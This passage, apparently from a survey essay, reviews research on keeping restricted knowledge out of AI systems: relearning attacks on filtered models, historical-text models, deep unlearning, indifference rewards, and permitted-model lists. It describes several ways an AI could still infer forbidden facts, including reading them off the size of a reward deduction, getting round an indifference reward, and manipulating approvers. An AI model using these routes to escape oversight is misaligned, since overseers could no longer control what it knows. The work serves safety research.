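These results weaken the evidence that filtered models resist relearning. The attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' models used at most about 300 million tokens, which Marosi and Antal calculate is 0.055% of the original training data, so an attacker who trained the models for longer might have succeeded. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge running the attack longer would cost little, but expect collecting good training material would be harder. The harmless stand-in material they used, together with its tests,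 reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

### Models trained on old text

A cutoff date puts everything discovered after it off limits, so no one has to list the forbidden facts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 does not reliably remove its knowledge of what came later. Several groups have therefore trained models entirely on old text.

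*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues suggest asking such models for inventions and discoveries made after their cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test, in which a model with a cutoff of 1911 would have to discover general relativity. Levine and colleagues do not report results for any of these tests.

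They did test whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python programs after seeing a few examples. The models had 100 attempts at each problem, and all their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. For instance, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Success rates rose slowly with model size. Because the examples supplied much of the missing knowledge, the test mainly shows how well the models can use new information.

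The writer Robin Sloan tried a question closer to a real discovery. He asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic, an algebra of true and false statements. Talkie's answer was no. Claude Shannon showed in the late 1930s that switching circuits can carry out Boole's logic, and the ideas he used about both were already in print by 1930. Sloan calls his question an unfair test, since nobody had trained talkie to reason at length.

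Questions about later events are less informative, because the text available in 1930 did not determine the answers. When asked about a second world war, talkie replied that one was unlikely but named several possible flashpoints, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026).

These models also contain little knowledge of their own times. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with talkie and with GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model trained on text from up to 1900, using questions that a modern model had already answered correctly. Each question described a historical event, and the models had to give the year and an explanation.

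| Model | Events before the cutoff, with correct year and explanation | Events after the cutoff, with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM (version with the most instruction training) | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 34.5% | 0.9% |

A model that cannot recall most of these events from before its cutoff may also not know the premises of a later discovery, even if they were in its training data. If it fails to make the discovery, that is only weak evidence that a stronger reasoner would fail too.

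The last column is evidence of the opposite problem, later text leaking into the training data. The percentages are small, but a few leaked passages would be enough to spoil a test of one discovery. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Leaks can come from modern introductions or footnotes in old books, or from wrong dates in library records. Luo and colleagues traced their model's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a series of volumes that the library had filed under the year the series began.

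Leakage can also occur when developers train a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's replies during this stage. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by allowing only replies whose words, apart from some common function words, came from a historical source.

Larger models may make better tests. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training one comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest models of this kind. *Lüshi-1840* (October 2026) extends the approach to Classical Chinese, with a cutoff of 1840.

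### What makes rebuilding easier

The amount of related material left in training seems to matter a great deal. Marosi and Antal removed training on chess positions in which the king is not in check but an otherwise normal move would expose it to attack. This reduced the remaining games' contribution to the withheld skill by 63%, while removing random groups of positions reduced it by 19% or 33%. A designer can therefore make restricted facts harder to rebuild by also withholding closely related ones, even without knowing exactly how the model would rebuild them.

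The related material also has to be the right kind. Marosi and Antal trained a model on replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. The share of probability the model gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new positions of that type, but fell slightly, from 39% to 35%, in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

Models struggled with additional steps of inference when they could not write out their reasoning. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, some questions asked about a typical food of the unnamed city, so the model had to work out the country as well. It gave the right answer an average probability of 57% when the alternatives were foods from neighboring countries. Applying one hidden function to the result of another was much harder. Models scored only 6 percentage points above the baseline, even though they had practiced this with other functions.

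Stronger models generally did better. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, and its average error in predicting distances was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two models may have differed in other ways that OpenAI had not disclosed.

Time to reason may matter most, but these experiments provide the least evidence about it. The physicists at Livermore had two and a half years, while most of the language models had to answer at once. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied how much their models could reason and found that a higher monofact rate helped at every setting. The AI proofs of 2026 show how far long reasoning can go when all the premises are available. None of the experiments with filtered or historical text gave a model as strong as those behind the proofs hours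 to work on the missing subject.

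## Removing the premises along with the fact

*Machine unlearning* adjusts a trained language model so that it stops producing a particular fact but keeps as much of its other knowledge as possible. This takes far less compute than filtering the training data and training the model again.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, pointed out that removing one fact may achieve little. In their example, a model knows that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. A developer removes the first fact and keeps the other two. Anyone who gets those two from the model can still infer that Wyatt is Camila's child, given the rule that a man's children are also his wife's. (Real families often break this rule, but the fictitious families in the study follow it.)

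Wu and colleagues call this superficial unlearning. *Deep unlearning* removes a fact along with enough other facts that nobody can deduce it from the rest. It is the most direct attempt to close a region inside a model. A developer can try to remove a premise from a model, which a publisher cannot do with a person who already knows it.

### Minimal sets

Write K for the facts the model knows, U for the facts a method removes, and Ω(X) for the deductive closure of X under a given list of rules. A method deeply unlearns the target fact *t* if

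t ∉ Ω(K \ U)

The target fact *t* must not be deducible from the facts the model still knows. A method that erased all the model's knowledge would pass this test, so Wu and colleagues also define a *minimal deep unlearning set*. Removing such a set makes *t* impossible to deduce, and putting back any one of its members makes *t* deducible again.

Suppose the model in the example knows four facts:

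- *t*: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- *h*: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- *w*: Xavier's wife is Camila.
- *f*: Wyatt's father is Xavier.

Under the rules, *h* and *w* entail each other, and either one entails *t* when combined with *f*, so the premise sets for *t* are {h, f} and {w, f}. The minimal deep unlearning sets are {t, f} and {t, h, w}. The second is larger but still minimal because none of its members is superfluous.

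A minimal set of removed facts is also an inference-closed region under the same rules. If the remaining facts entailed one of the removed facts, the developer could put that fact back without making anything new deducible, so the set would not be minimal.

Wu and colleagues score unlearning methods with two measures. *Recall* is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

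Recall = max |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|, taken over all minimal sets U\*

*Accuracy* is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model retains. If a method removes *t* and *h*, it removes half of {t, f} and two-thirds of {t, h, w}, so its recall is 67%. Its accuracy is 100%, because the model retains *f*, the only fact outside the second set.

In this example *t* still follows from *w* and *f*. The target remains deducible whenever recall is below 100%, because the method has not fully removed any minimal set.

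### One fact from every premise set

To protect *t*, the developer must remove *t* and at least one fact from each of its premise sets. These removed premises form a *hitting set*, a collection that includes at least one member of every set on a list. Kernel contraction, the method from the theory of belief change, involves the same problem.

Finding some hitting set is easy, since the developer can remove every premise. Finding the smallest is NP-hard, and starting with the most widely used premise can remove more facts than necessary. Suppose there are six premise sets. The fact *g* belongs to four of them, *p* belongs to three, and *q* belongs to the other three. Removing *p* and *q* breaks all six sets. If the developer removes *g* first, the two remaining sets may have no member in common, and the developer then has to remove two more facts, for a total of three.

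Computing recall exactly is hard for a similar reason. It requires finding the minimal set that overlaps most with what the method removed. Wu and colleagues therefore collect many minimal sets by repeatedly running a two-stage random search, and use the best match.

1. **Search.** Start a removal list with the target. Find every way the rules can produce the target from other facts. Whenever a combination contains nothing on the list, add one of its facts at random. Then do the same for each fact added, until no listed fact has an unbroken derivation.
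2. **Prune.** Go through the list in random order and put a fact back if the target still can't be deduced once the model has that fact again. Repeat until nothing more can go back.

In Camila's family, the search starts with *t* and finds the combinations {h, f} and {w, f}. Suppose it picks *h* from the first. The second contains nothing on the list yet, so the search picks from it too, perhaps *f*. It then finds that *w* entails *h*, and adds *w*. All four facts are now on the list, which is more than necessary.

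The result of pruning depends on the order in which the procedure tries the facts. If it tries *h* first, it can put back *h* and then *w*, because both are useless without *f*. This leaves {t, f} removed. If it tries *f* first, it can put *f* back, which leaves {t, h, w} removed.

The search has to follow derivations backward because a removed premise may itself be deducible. For example, removing *h* does not block the derivation if the developer overlooks *w*.

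### The cost of forgetting one relative

Wu and colleagues tested deep unlearning on 100 fictitious people. They wrote 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules connecting the family relationships. They trained four language models on all 700 facts, then tried to make each model forget 55 of the family facts, one at a time. For more than half of the facts, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to remove. Forgetting a single fact could require removing more than ten facts.

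They compared four standard unlearning methods. The simplest, *gradient ascent*, trains the model in reverse to make the unwanted answer less likely. It could remove a target alone without much other damage, but no method achieved 80% recall while keeping 80% of the other facts. The best result at 80% recall came from gradient ascent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which kept 77% of the other facts, losing roughly 160 out of 700 to forget one. With losses limited to 20%, the best recall was 75%.

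Even the 80% standard is lenient, since the target remains deducible until recall reaches 100%.

Most of the damage was to facts close to the target. When gradient ascent reached 80% recall on the two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts. These models generally did better than those with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts are connected, which might help unlearning remove related facts together.

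The researchers gave each method only the target fact, not the sets of premises that entail it, then increased the strength of the unlearning until enough related facts disappeared as a side effect. A method that removed selected premises might do less damage.

### When the premises form a path

The choice is much easier if every inference is a chain of links. Each person can then be drawn as a point and each fact as a line between two points. Camila's marriage links her to Xavier, and Wyatt's parentage links him to Xavier, so the two premises form a path from Camila to Wyatt. To protect the target, the developer has to remove at least one fact from every path between Camila and Wyatt.

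This is the *minimum cut* problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. One method treats each line as a pipe whose capacity is the loss from removing that fact. The greatest flow the pipes can carry from one end to the other equals the total loss from the minimum cut.

The method does not need to list the paths. For example, if a chain has ten steps and either of two facts can supply each step, there are 1,024 paths, but removing both facts at any one step cuts them all.

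Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015), in *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, studied the problem of finding the smallest number of rows that someone must delete from a database to make a query false. They worked out which cases are easy for conjunctive queries that use each table at most once. For chain-like queries, network flow finds the answer quickly.

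Closing the chain into a triangle makes the problem NP-complete. Suppose one table links suppliers to factories, another links factories to parts, and a third links parts to suppliers. The query checks whether any supplier, factory and part are all linked to one another. No fast method is known for finding the fewest rows to delete so that no such triangle remains. Freire and colleagues show that, for every query of the type they studied, the problem is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete, and they give a test to determine which. *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries* (2026) proves that the same division holds for queries over a single table of pairs, even when a query uses that table more than once. Researchers have conjectured that it holds for all conjunctive queries.

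Deleting the fewest facts does not always do the least harm. In one of Freire and colleagues' examples, deleting a single row removes an unwanted result but also removes a second result that someone might need. Deleting two other rows removes only the unwanted result. A developer therefore has to decide whether to minimize the number of deleted facts or the loss of other conclusions.

### Finding the cheapest cut in a model

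*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies minimum cuts to language models using a method called DUMIC, which needs no written list of rules. In one of the paper's examples, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings in the Harry Potter novels may still know that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. DUMIC looks for such routes to a forgotten fact in three steps.

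1. **Search.** Ask the model for facts about the first person in the target, then about everyone and everything mentioned in its answers, and so on, looking for paths to the second person. A technique for reading words from the model's internal layers supplies further names that the model did not mention.
2. **Verify.** Ask another language model whether the facts on each path really support the target, because two people can be connected in ways that prove nothing. Then discard facts that the original model doesn't reliably know.
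3. **Cut.** Give each remaining fact a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, and find the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path.

The scoring favors removing facts the model is less sure of. It doesn't measure how useful a fact is or how much else depends on it.

The researchers chose 100 facts from the novels as targets for each of two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They compared removing only the targets, removing the targets and the minimum cuts, and removing the targets and every supporting fact the search had found. They tried each option with five unlearning methods, and the table gives the averages across those methods.

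| Model | What the researchers tried to remove | Facts | Effectiveness | Same answers about nearby facts | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | targets only | 100 | 0.76 | 89% | 0.89 |
| Qwen | targets and cheapest cuts | 236 | 0.92 | 79% | 0.89 |
| Qwen | targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.95 | 67% | 0.88 |
| Gemma | targets only | 100 | 0.41 | 92% | 0.76 |
| Gemma | targets and cheapest cuts | 232 | 0.63 | 90% | 0.70 |
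| Gemma | targets and all supporting facts | 639 | 0.80 | 39% | 0.29 |

Before unlearning, the reasoning scores were 0.90 for Qwen and 0.81 for Gemma.

On Qwen, removing only a minimum cut of the supporting facts achieved most of the effectiveness of removing them all, with less damage to nearby facts. On Gemma, it did much less damage than full removal but left many more paths usable. In attempts to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma, two of the five methods changed every answer about nearby facts and reduced the model's reasoning score to zero. Both methods still got perfect effectiveness scores, because a wrong answer about any fact on a path counts as breaking the path.

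Some of the improvement on Qwen came from extra training. When the researchers enlarged the targets-only set to 236 examples, average effectiveness rose from 0.76 to 0.84 without targeting supporting facts. This was about half the gain from the minimum cuts, with less damage to nearby facts. Choosing which premises to remove still helped with all five methods, but by less than the gains in the table.

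The effectiveness score also differs from the strict definition of deep unlearning. Each path scores 1 if it is broken, or a fraction if the model has only become less confident, and the effectiveness score is the average. Qwen's targets had about 32 known supporting paths each, so a score of 0.92 could leave two or three paths per target untouched, and one intact path is enough to deduce the target.

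### Paths the search missed

DUMIC can cut only the paths it finds. To estimate how many supporting paths existed, Wang and colleagues built a reference map of 4,122 relationships from all seven novels, searched it for these paths, and kept only those whose facts were present in the model.

On Gemma, DUMIC's search found 1,376 valid paths, about 49% as many as the 2,794 in the reference map. On Qwen, it found 2,618, about 82% as many as the map's 3,197. The researchers did not report how many of DUMIC's paths were also in the map, so the share of known paths it found may be lower than these percentages. It found no path for 7 of Gemma's 100 targets and 4 of Qwen's, so it had no premises to remove for those.

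When the search did not read the models' internal layers, it found only 828 valid paths on Gemma and 2,218 on Qwen. A developer who relied on the models' written output would have missed hundreds of paths that the models' knowledge could support.

The method also worked less well as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, average effectiveness was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. With one of the five unlearning methods, it fell from nearly 1 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have covered the additional targets less thoroughly. The trend is discouraging for anyone who wants to remove a whole scientific subject from a model, since a subject would contain far more than 200 facts.

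### Six patterns of reasoning

Some inferences don't follow a path between two names. In the earlier example of the anonymous complaint, the absences of Ana, Ben and Carla showed that Dev wrote it. None of those facts mentions Dev, so a search for paths from Dev to the complaint would not find them.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests six patterns of reasoning. Each question indirectly uses a single fact that a model was supposed to forget. For example, a question might ask which continent a person's country of citizenship is on, which depends on the country without naming it.

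The table shows how far a model's accuracy on each type of question fell after unlearning, as a percentage of its original accuracy, for three unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to overlearn the unwanted facts, then subtracts the resulting change from the original. Attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the unwanted text.

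| Pattern | Example | Task vector | Gradient ascent | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which country was he a citizen of? | 59% | 72% | 6% |
| Chain | He was French, and France is in Europe, so he was a citizen of a European country. | 64% | 83% | −16% |
| Applying a rule | Every Seeker must catch the Snitch, and Harry is a Seeker, so Harry must catch it. | 53% | 77% | −55% |
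| Two names for one thing | Voldemort is Tom Riddle, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. | 40% | 69% | 62% |
| Shared property | Hedwig and Pigwidgeon are both owls. | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Elimination | The minister is Fudge or Scrimgeour, and it isn't Scrimgeour, so it's Fudge. | 35% | 33% | 71% |
| Denying a consequence | Every student learns magic, and X doesn't, so X isn't a student. | 28% | 89% | −44% |

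A negative figure means that accuracy rose after unlearning. The task vector method reduced accuracy by 64% on chains but by only 28% on questions that reason from a denied consequence. Gradient ascent had its best result on those questions and its worst on elimination. Attention shifting did well on elimination and badly on chains. The weakest pattern also varied between models, so a developer cannot test one pattern and assume that the others are safe.

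Some of the figures measure retained knowledge better than others. One printed example of denying a consequence states that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that X won't learn it, then asks what follows. A model could answer from the question alone, so some of the weak results for that pattern may show only that the model can still reason, which nobody was trying to prevent.

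### Deleting a discovery to see whether a model can repeat it

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed a different use for deep unlearning, which is to test whether a model can make discoveries or only repeats what it has read. The experimenter chooses a known result, such as a theorem, and deletes it from the model along with its *forget-closure*, which includes every statement and paraphrase of the result, the intermediate results that entail it, and the chains of reasoning that lead to it. The model then gets the basic axioms and tools and tries to derive the result again. A proof checker or hidden tests check whether it succeeded.

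This test could use a modern model with all its other abilities, which is an advantage over training a model on old text. But Yang reported no experiments, and the forget-closure is hard to define. It can't include everything that entails the theorem, because that would include the axioms, which the model needs for the derivation. The experimenter has to decide which intermediate results are close enough to the theorem to delete, since deleting too few makes the test trivial and deleting too many may remove ordinary mathematics that any discoverer would have had.

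In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version with 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. For each algorithm, they trained three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to stop recalling it. They then gave the models programming problems that needed a solution as fast as the removed algorithm. The models could run code, submit it for testing and revise it after a failure.

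Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. A general hint about the approach allowed each model to recover three more. With step-by-step instructions, two of the models recovered all 20, so they could still write the programs.

These results are hard to interpret. The researchers suppressed recall of each algorithm but did not try to remove its premises, so the models had an easier task than the one Yang proposed. Some successes may also have come from memory, since after unlearning the models still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm in their answers to 18% to 28% of test questions.

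Failure doesn't show that the premises were missing either. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues left four models' knowledge intact but prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. Their success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points. A model can fail because it has lost a cue it normally uses to retrieve what it knows. All three models in the main experiment were also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so a stronger model may easily recover the nine algorithms they never did.

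### Known rules and complete searches

All these methods rely on somebody being able to list the ways of inferring a fact. The researchers could do this in the family experiment because they had written both the facts and the 48 rules. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might not know all the rules or everything the model has learned.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that fixed rules miss much of how people infer facts in practice. Someone who has never read that a person runs a company might infer it from reports that the person oversees its operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. Each report is only evidence, and no rule determines how much evidence is enough.

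Wei and colleagues therefore use another language model as a judge, in the role of the adversary. They first question the unlearned model about facts related to the target. For example, if the target is that Mount Fuji is a volcano, they ask whether it has a crater. They then give the related facts to the judge, which estimates how strongly those facts support the target. By this standard, the usual tests overestimate how well unlearning works. Even related facts that the unlearned model held with low confidence could help the judge.

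A judge can recognize inferences that nobody wrote down as rules, but it can't use facts that the search never found. Wei and colleagues keep the search manageable by taking candidate facts from a public knowledge base and limiting path length. Wang and colleagues search the model directly, but they also limit path length and say that finding all the related knowledge in a model is infeasible.

If a missing rule or an undiscovered path keeps a premise set off the developer's list, the target can still be inferred from that set even after the developer removes a fact from every set on the list. The class-based database test, by contrast, could err only by raising false alarms.

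A developer can compensate by removing everything near the target, but in the experiments, the damage grew quickly, and it may also affect knowledge that people need. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that models may combine seemingly harmless information for harmful purposes in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and that removing this information could seriously affect its beneficial uses.

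## Closing a region for an AI that is rewarded for learning

Filtering and unlearning control what a model knows when its training ends, but a research AI keeps learning from its own experiments. If its designer rewards it for gaining information, it has an incentive to investigate any question it can make progress on, including restricted ones. The designer might try to remove that incentive by giving no reward for learning about the region.

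Research systems with rewards of this kind already exist. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes one that receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, asks a language model several times whether the hypothesis is true, runs a program to test it on the data, and asks again with the results. If the model's average answer has moved from one side of 50% to the other, the system counts a surprise. It then looks for more hypotheses where surprises have been common. About two-thirds of these surprises also surprised experts in the relevant fields.

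### A reward that leaves out one question

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four equally likely answers has 2 bits. The *information gain* from an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

Let W be everything the AI studies and S the restricted question, whose answer depends only on W. Write G(W) for the information an observation gives about W, and G(S) for the information it gives about S. The *indifferent reward* is

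r = G(W) − G(S)

The AI's reward is the total information it gains minus the information it gains about the restricted question, S. If somebody tells it only the answer to S, the two amounts are equal and the reward is zero.

The subtraction does not make the AI lose pay for anything else. The uncertainty about W is the uncertainty about S plus the average uncertainty about W that would remain once S was known:

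H(W) = H(S) + H(W | S)

The reward is therefore the fall in H(W | S). On average, an observation gives the AI the same reward it would give a researcher who already knew the answer to S and was fully rewarded for learning the rest.

The two coin tosses, A and B, show how much depends on when the designer calculates the reward. W is the pair of results, with an entropy of 2 bits, and S is whether they differ, with an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose the AI looks at A and can then look at B. The designer could

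1. score each observation alone, against the AI's original beliefs,
2. score each observation against the history, meaning everything the AI has already seen, or
3. score against the history and also deduct a penalty of λ bits for every bit that the whole history reveals about S.

The table applies the definition to each rule, with λ equal to 1.

| Rule | Pay for A | Pay for B after A | Total for both |
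|---|---|---|---|
| Each observation alone | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 |
| Against the history | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Against the history, with a penalty | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

The first rule rewards the AI for looking at both tosses, so it looks at both and learns S. This rule fails in the same way as a reviewer who approves facts one at a time. Under the second rule, looking at B after A adds nothing to the AI's reward, so the reward gives it no reason either way. Under the third, looking at B after A lowers the reward by a bit, so the AI stops after A.

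AutoDiscovery originally used the first kind of scoring, measuring every surprise against the language model's original beliefs, whatever the system had found since. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in runs of 200 hypotheses. Under this scoring, an average of 85 hypotheses per run counted as surprises. When the model first read the 25 most similar earlier findings, the number fell by about 32, because earlier findings had made many later ones predictable.

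The same study suggests that changing an AI's reward may not be enough to steer it. Switching to the history-based reward alone left the number of genuine surprises almost the same. The number rose, by 31% on average, only when Agarwal and colleagues also changed how the system chose its next hypothesis. Searching for similar findings is also a poor way to protect a secret, since two premises that together reveal it may look nothing alike, as with a list of users' numbers and a record of website visits.

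### What indifference leaves open

The second rule makes the AI indifferent to S, but it does not close the region. If a user offers the AI even a tenth of a bit of reward for a report that requires B, the AI gains by looking at B. The AI may also come across B in a file it opened for another reason. It could also ask for the answer to S first, for no reward, and then look at A for one bit. It would then know everything and have received the same reward as if it had stopped after A.

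The penalty in the third rule gives the AI a reason to avoid the answer, but when λ is 1, any other task that gives a reward of more than one bit for B outweighs the penalty. Raising λ makes the AI turn down larger rewards for B, but it also makes the AI avoid useful observations that reveal only a little about S. For example, an observation that gives 1 bit in all, including 0.2 bits about S, earns 0.8 bits before the penalty. If λ is above 4, the penalty is more than 0.8 bits, so the AI loses by making the observation.

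The designer has to give up more when a permitted subject is more closely related to S. *Private Private Information* (2021) considers a recommender who wants to tell an employer as much as possible about an applicant's qualifications without revealing a sensitive attribute. The more strongly the qualifications correlate with that attribute, the less the recommender can say.

*FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026) tests a closely related reward in experiments on data collection. It chooses which data to gather by their expected information about a target, minus a weighted penalty for information about a sensitive attribute. For example, an insurer may want to learn about risk without learning to base its estimates on skin color. *FairBED* separates two quantities that a penalty could cover. *Leakage* is what the data reveal about the attribute directly. *Coupling* is how much the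 target and the attribute would reveal about each other to someone who has the data.

The coin tosses show why both matter. Suppose A is the target, S is the attribute and B is the data. B alone gives no information about S, so the leakage is zero. But anyone who has B can work out S from A, so the coupling is one bit. A penalty on coupling would discourage the AI from collecting B even before it had seen A.

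In one experiment, a system placed ten sensors to locate a hidden source. One of the source's coordinates was the target, and the other was the sensitive attribute. Penalizing leakage alone sometimes produced more coupling than no penalty. Penalizing both leakage and coupling, at the largest weight tested, cut coupling by 96%.

The loss of accuracy was greater with real records. Hedman and colleagues tried to use census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 without revealing each person's sex. Half the people in the data earned that much. With the same heavy penalty, accuracy in predicting income fell from 83.8% to 66.6%, while an adversary's accuracy in predicting sex fell from 75.8% to 62.0%. A designer can also let the system stop early, because collecting nothing scores zero, which is better than making an observation with a negative score.

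Indifference has a longer history as a way to control what an AI does. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serve drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot is rewarded for serving drinks, so it gives wristbands to everyone, including teenagers. One remedy is to base the reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The robot then gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands.

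An AI with no incentive to change something may still change it as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that removing the incentive is enough only when the thing is *stable*, meaning actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet.

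Many restricted facts are not stable in this sense. An AI studying web traffic has ordinary reasons to read both of the server's tables, which together give it enough information to infer who visited what, even if nothing rewards it for doing so. Indifference removes a motive for learning a restricted fact, but whether the region is closed still depends on what the permitted observations entail.

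### The scorer's knowledge

Deducting G(S) requires calculating how each observation changes the probabilities of the possible answers to S. After both coin tosses, doing this exactly means working out whether the results differ. An AI that calculates its own reward this way therefore learns the restricted answer.

The designer can avoid this by deducting from the AI's reward the gain it should expect before it looks. An AI that has seen A can work out that B would settle S, even if it doesn't know what B is. But to do this it has to know how B bears on S, and it then knows exactly where to look for the answer.

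A separate scorer would keep this knowledge out of the AI, but it would have to detect every inference the AI can make. A weaker scorer might give full reward for an observation that completes a premise set. Hedman and colleagues found a version of this problem in their own method. A scorer with separate models of the target and the attribute always calculates zero coupling, regardless of the data, because neither model represents how the target and the attribute are related.

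Trying to avoid any model of the restricted subject causes a different problem. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asks how an AI could be very good at predicting everything in the world except the contents of someone's basement. Since most facts are connected to many others, he expects that simple attempts to exclude the basement would lead the AI to build something that was not technically a model of it but did the same job. In his similar example, a mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime might have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111. He adds that the exclusion need not be perfect in practice, since the designer may accept some errors elsewhere and some knowledge of the basement.

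The reward can also reveal the region. If learning the result of an unrelated coin toss earns the AI one bit of reward and learning B earns it nothing, the AI can infer that B is related to a restricted question, much as a recipient learns from a censor's refusal.

The size of the deduction can reveal the answer. Suppose S is equally likely to be true or false, and a test for it comes out positive half the time when S is true and never when S is false. The AI runs the test, but only the scorer can interpret the raw measurement.

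| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of S afterward | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1/4 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Negative | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.08 bits |

An AI that knows how the reward works can infer that S is true when it sees a deduction of one bit. The scorer can prevent this by deducting the average, about 0.31 bits, whatever the result. A censor uses the same solution when it refuses to answer whether or not the true answer would leak the secret. The solution has the same limit here, because the AI still learns that the test bears on S.

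### Listing what the AI may model

So far the designer has listed what is forbidden and left the rest open. The designer could instead list what the AI may learn or model and forbid everything else. Leaving a harmless subject off this list only makes the AI less useful, whereas a premise left off a forbidden list stays available to the AI.

A permitted list can still let the AI infer restricted facts, because if both of the server's tables are on it, the AI can combine them as before. The earlier definition of closure still applies, with the permitted list in place of everything outside the region. The advantage is that the designer can write down everything that is permitted and test it, which isn't possible with a forbidden list.

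The best-known proposal of this kind is the *behaviorist genie*, described on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety. It is an AI that carries out tasks but models minds only in permitted ways. The name refers to psychologists who avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads. For instance, the AI might predict that pedestrians stop at red lights, but not what a particular pedestrian believes.

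The restriction would make it harder for the AI to deceive or manipulate its programmers, because it could not model them in detail. The AI would also be less likely to simulate a person so thoroughly that the simulation could suffer, which writers on the subject call "mind crime". It could still be extremely good at engineering and other work with physical objects.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, that human approval is better evidence of good work when the AI has no model of people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a city, and human experts judge the design. If the AI has no model of people, a design that looks good to the experts probably is good. But an AI with a detailed model of what people approve of could use it to produce a design that only looks good.

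They also argue that models of people make programming errors more dangerous. If a mistake reverses the AI's goal, an AI that solves abstract puzzles will merely do badly at puzzles, while an AI that pursues human preferences may work against them.

Enforcing the restriction would be difficult because the designer needs a reliable way to tell when the AI is modeling a person, including when it is modeling something that people only partly affect, such as traffic or prices. Arbital suggests that human monitors could approve each new subject, but warns that an AI might try to open a new area of human modeling every second. That would be 86,400 requests a day, and if each took a minute to check, the monitoring would require 180 people working eight-hour days.

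Even tasks that seem unrelated to people can contain information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant note that puzzles reveal something about whoever designed them, and that a transit system is designed for human passengers. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to acquire models of people than one trained on human writing and video. Today's language models learn from human writing, so the proposal would require building AI very differently.

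Forbidding an AI to model people might also make it harder to supervise. If people correct the AI's reasoning as well as its results, their corrections teach it how they think. The ban may therefore mean giving up a kind of oversight that could prevent other failures.

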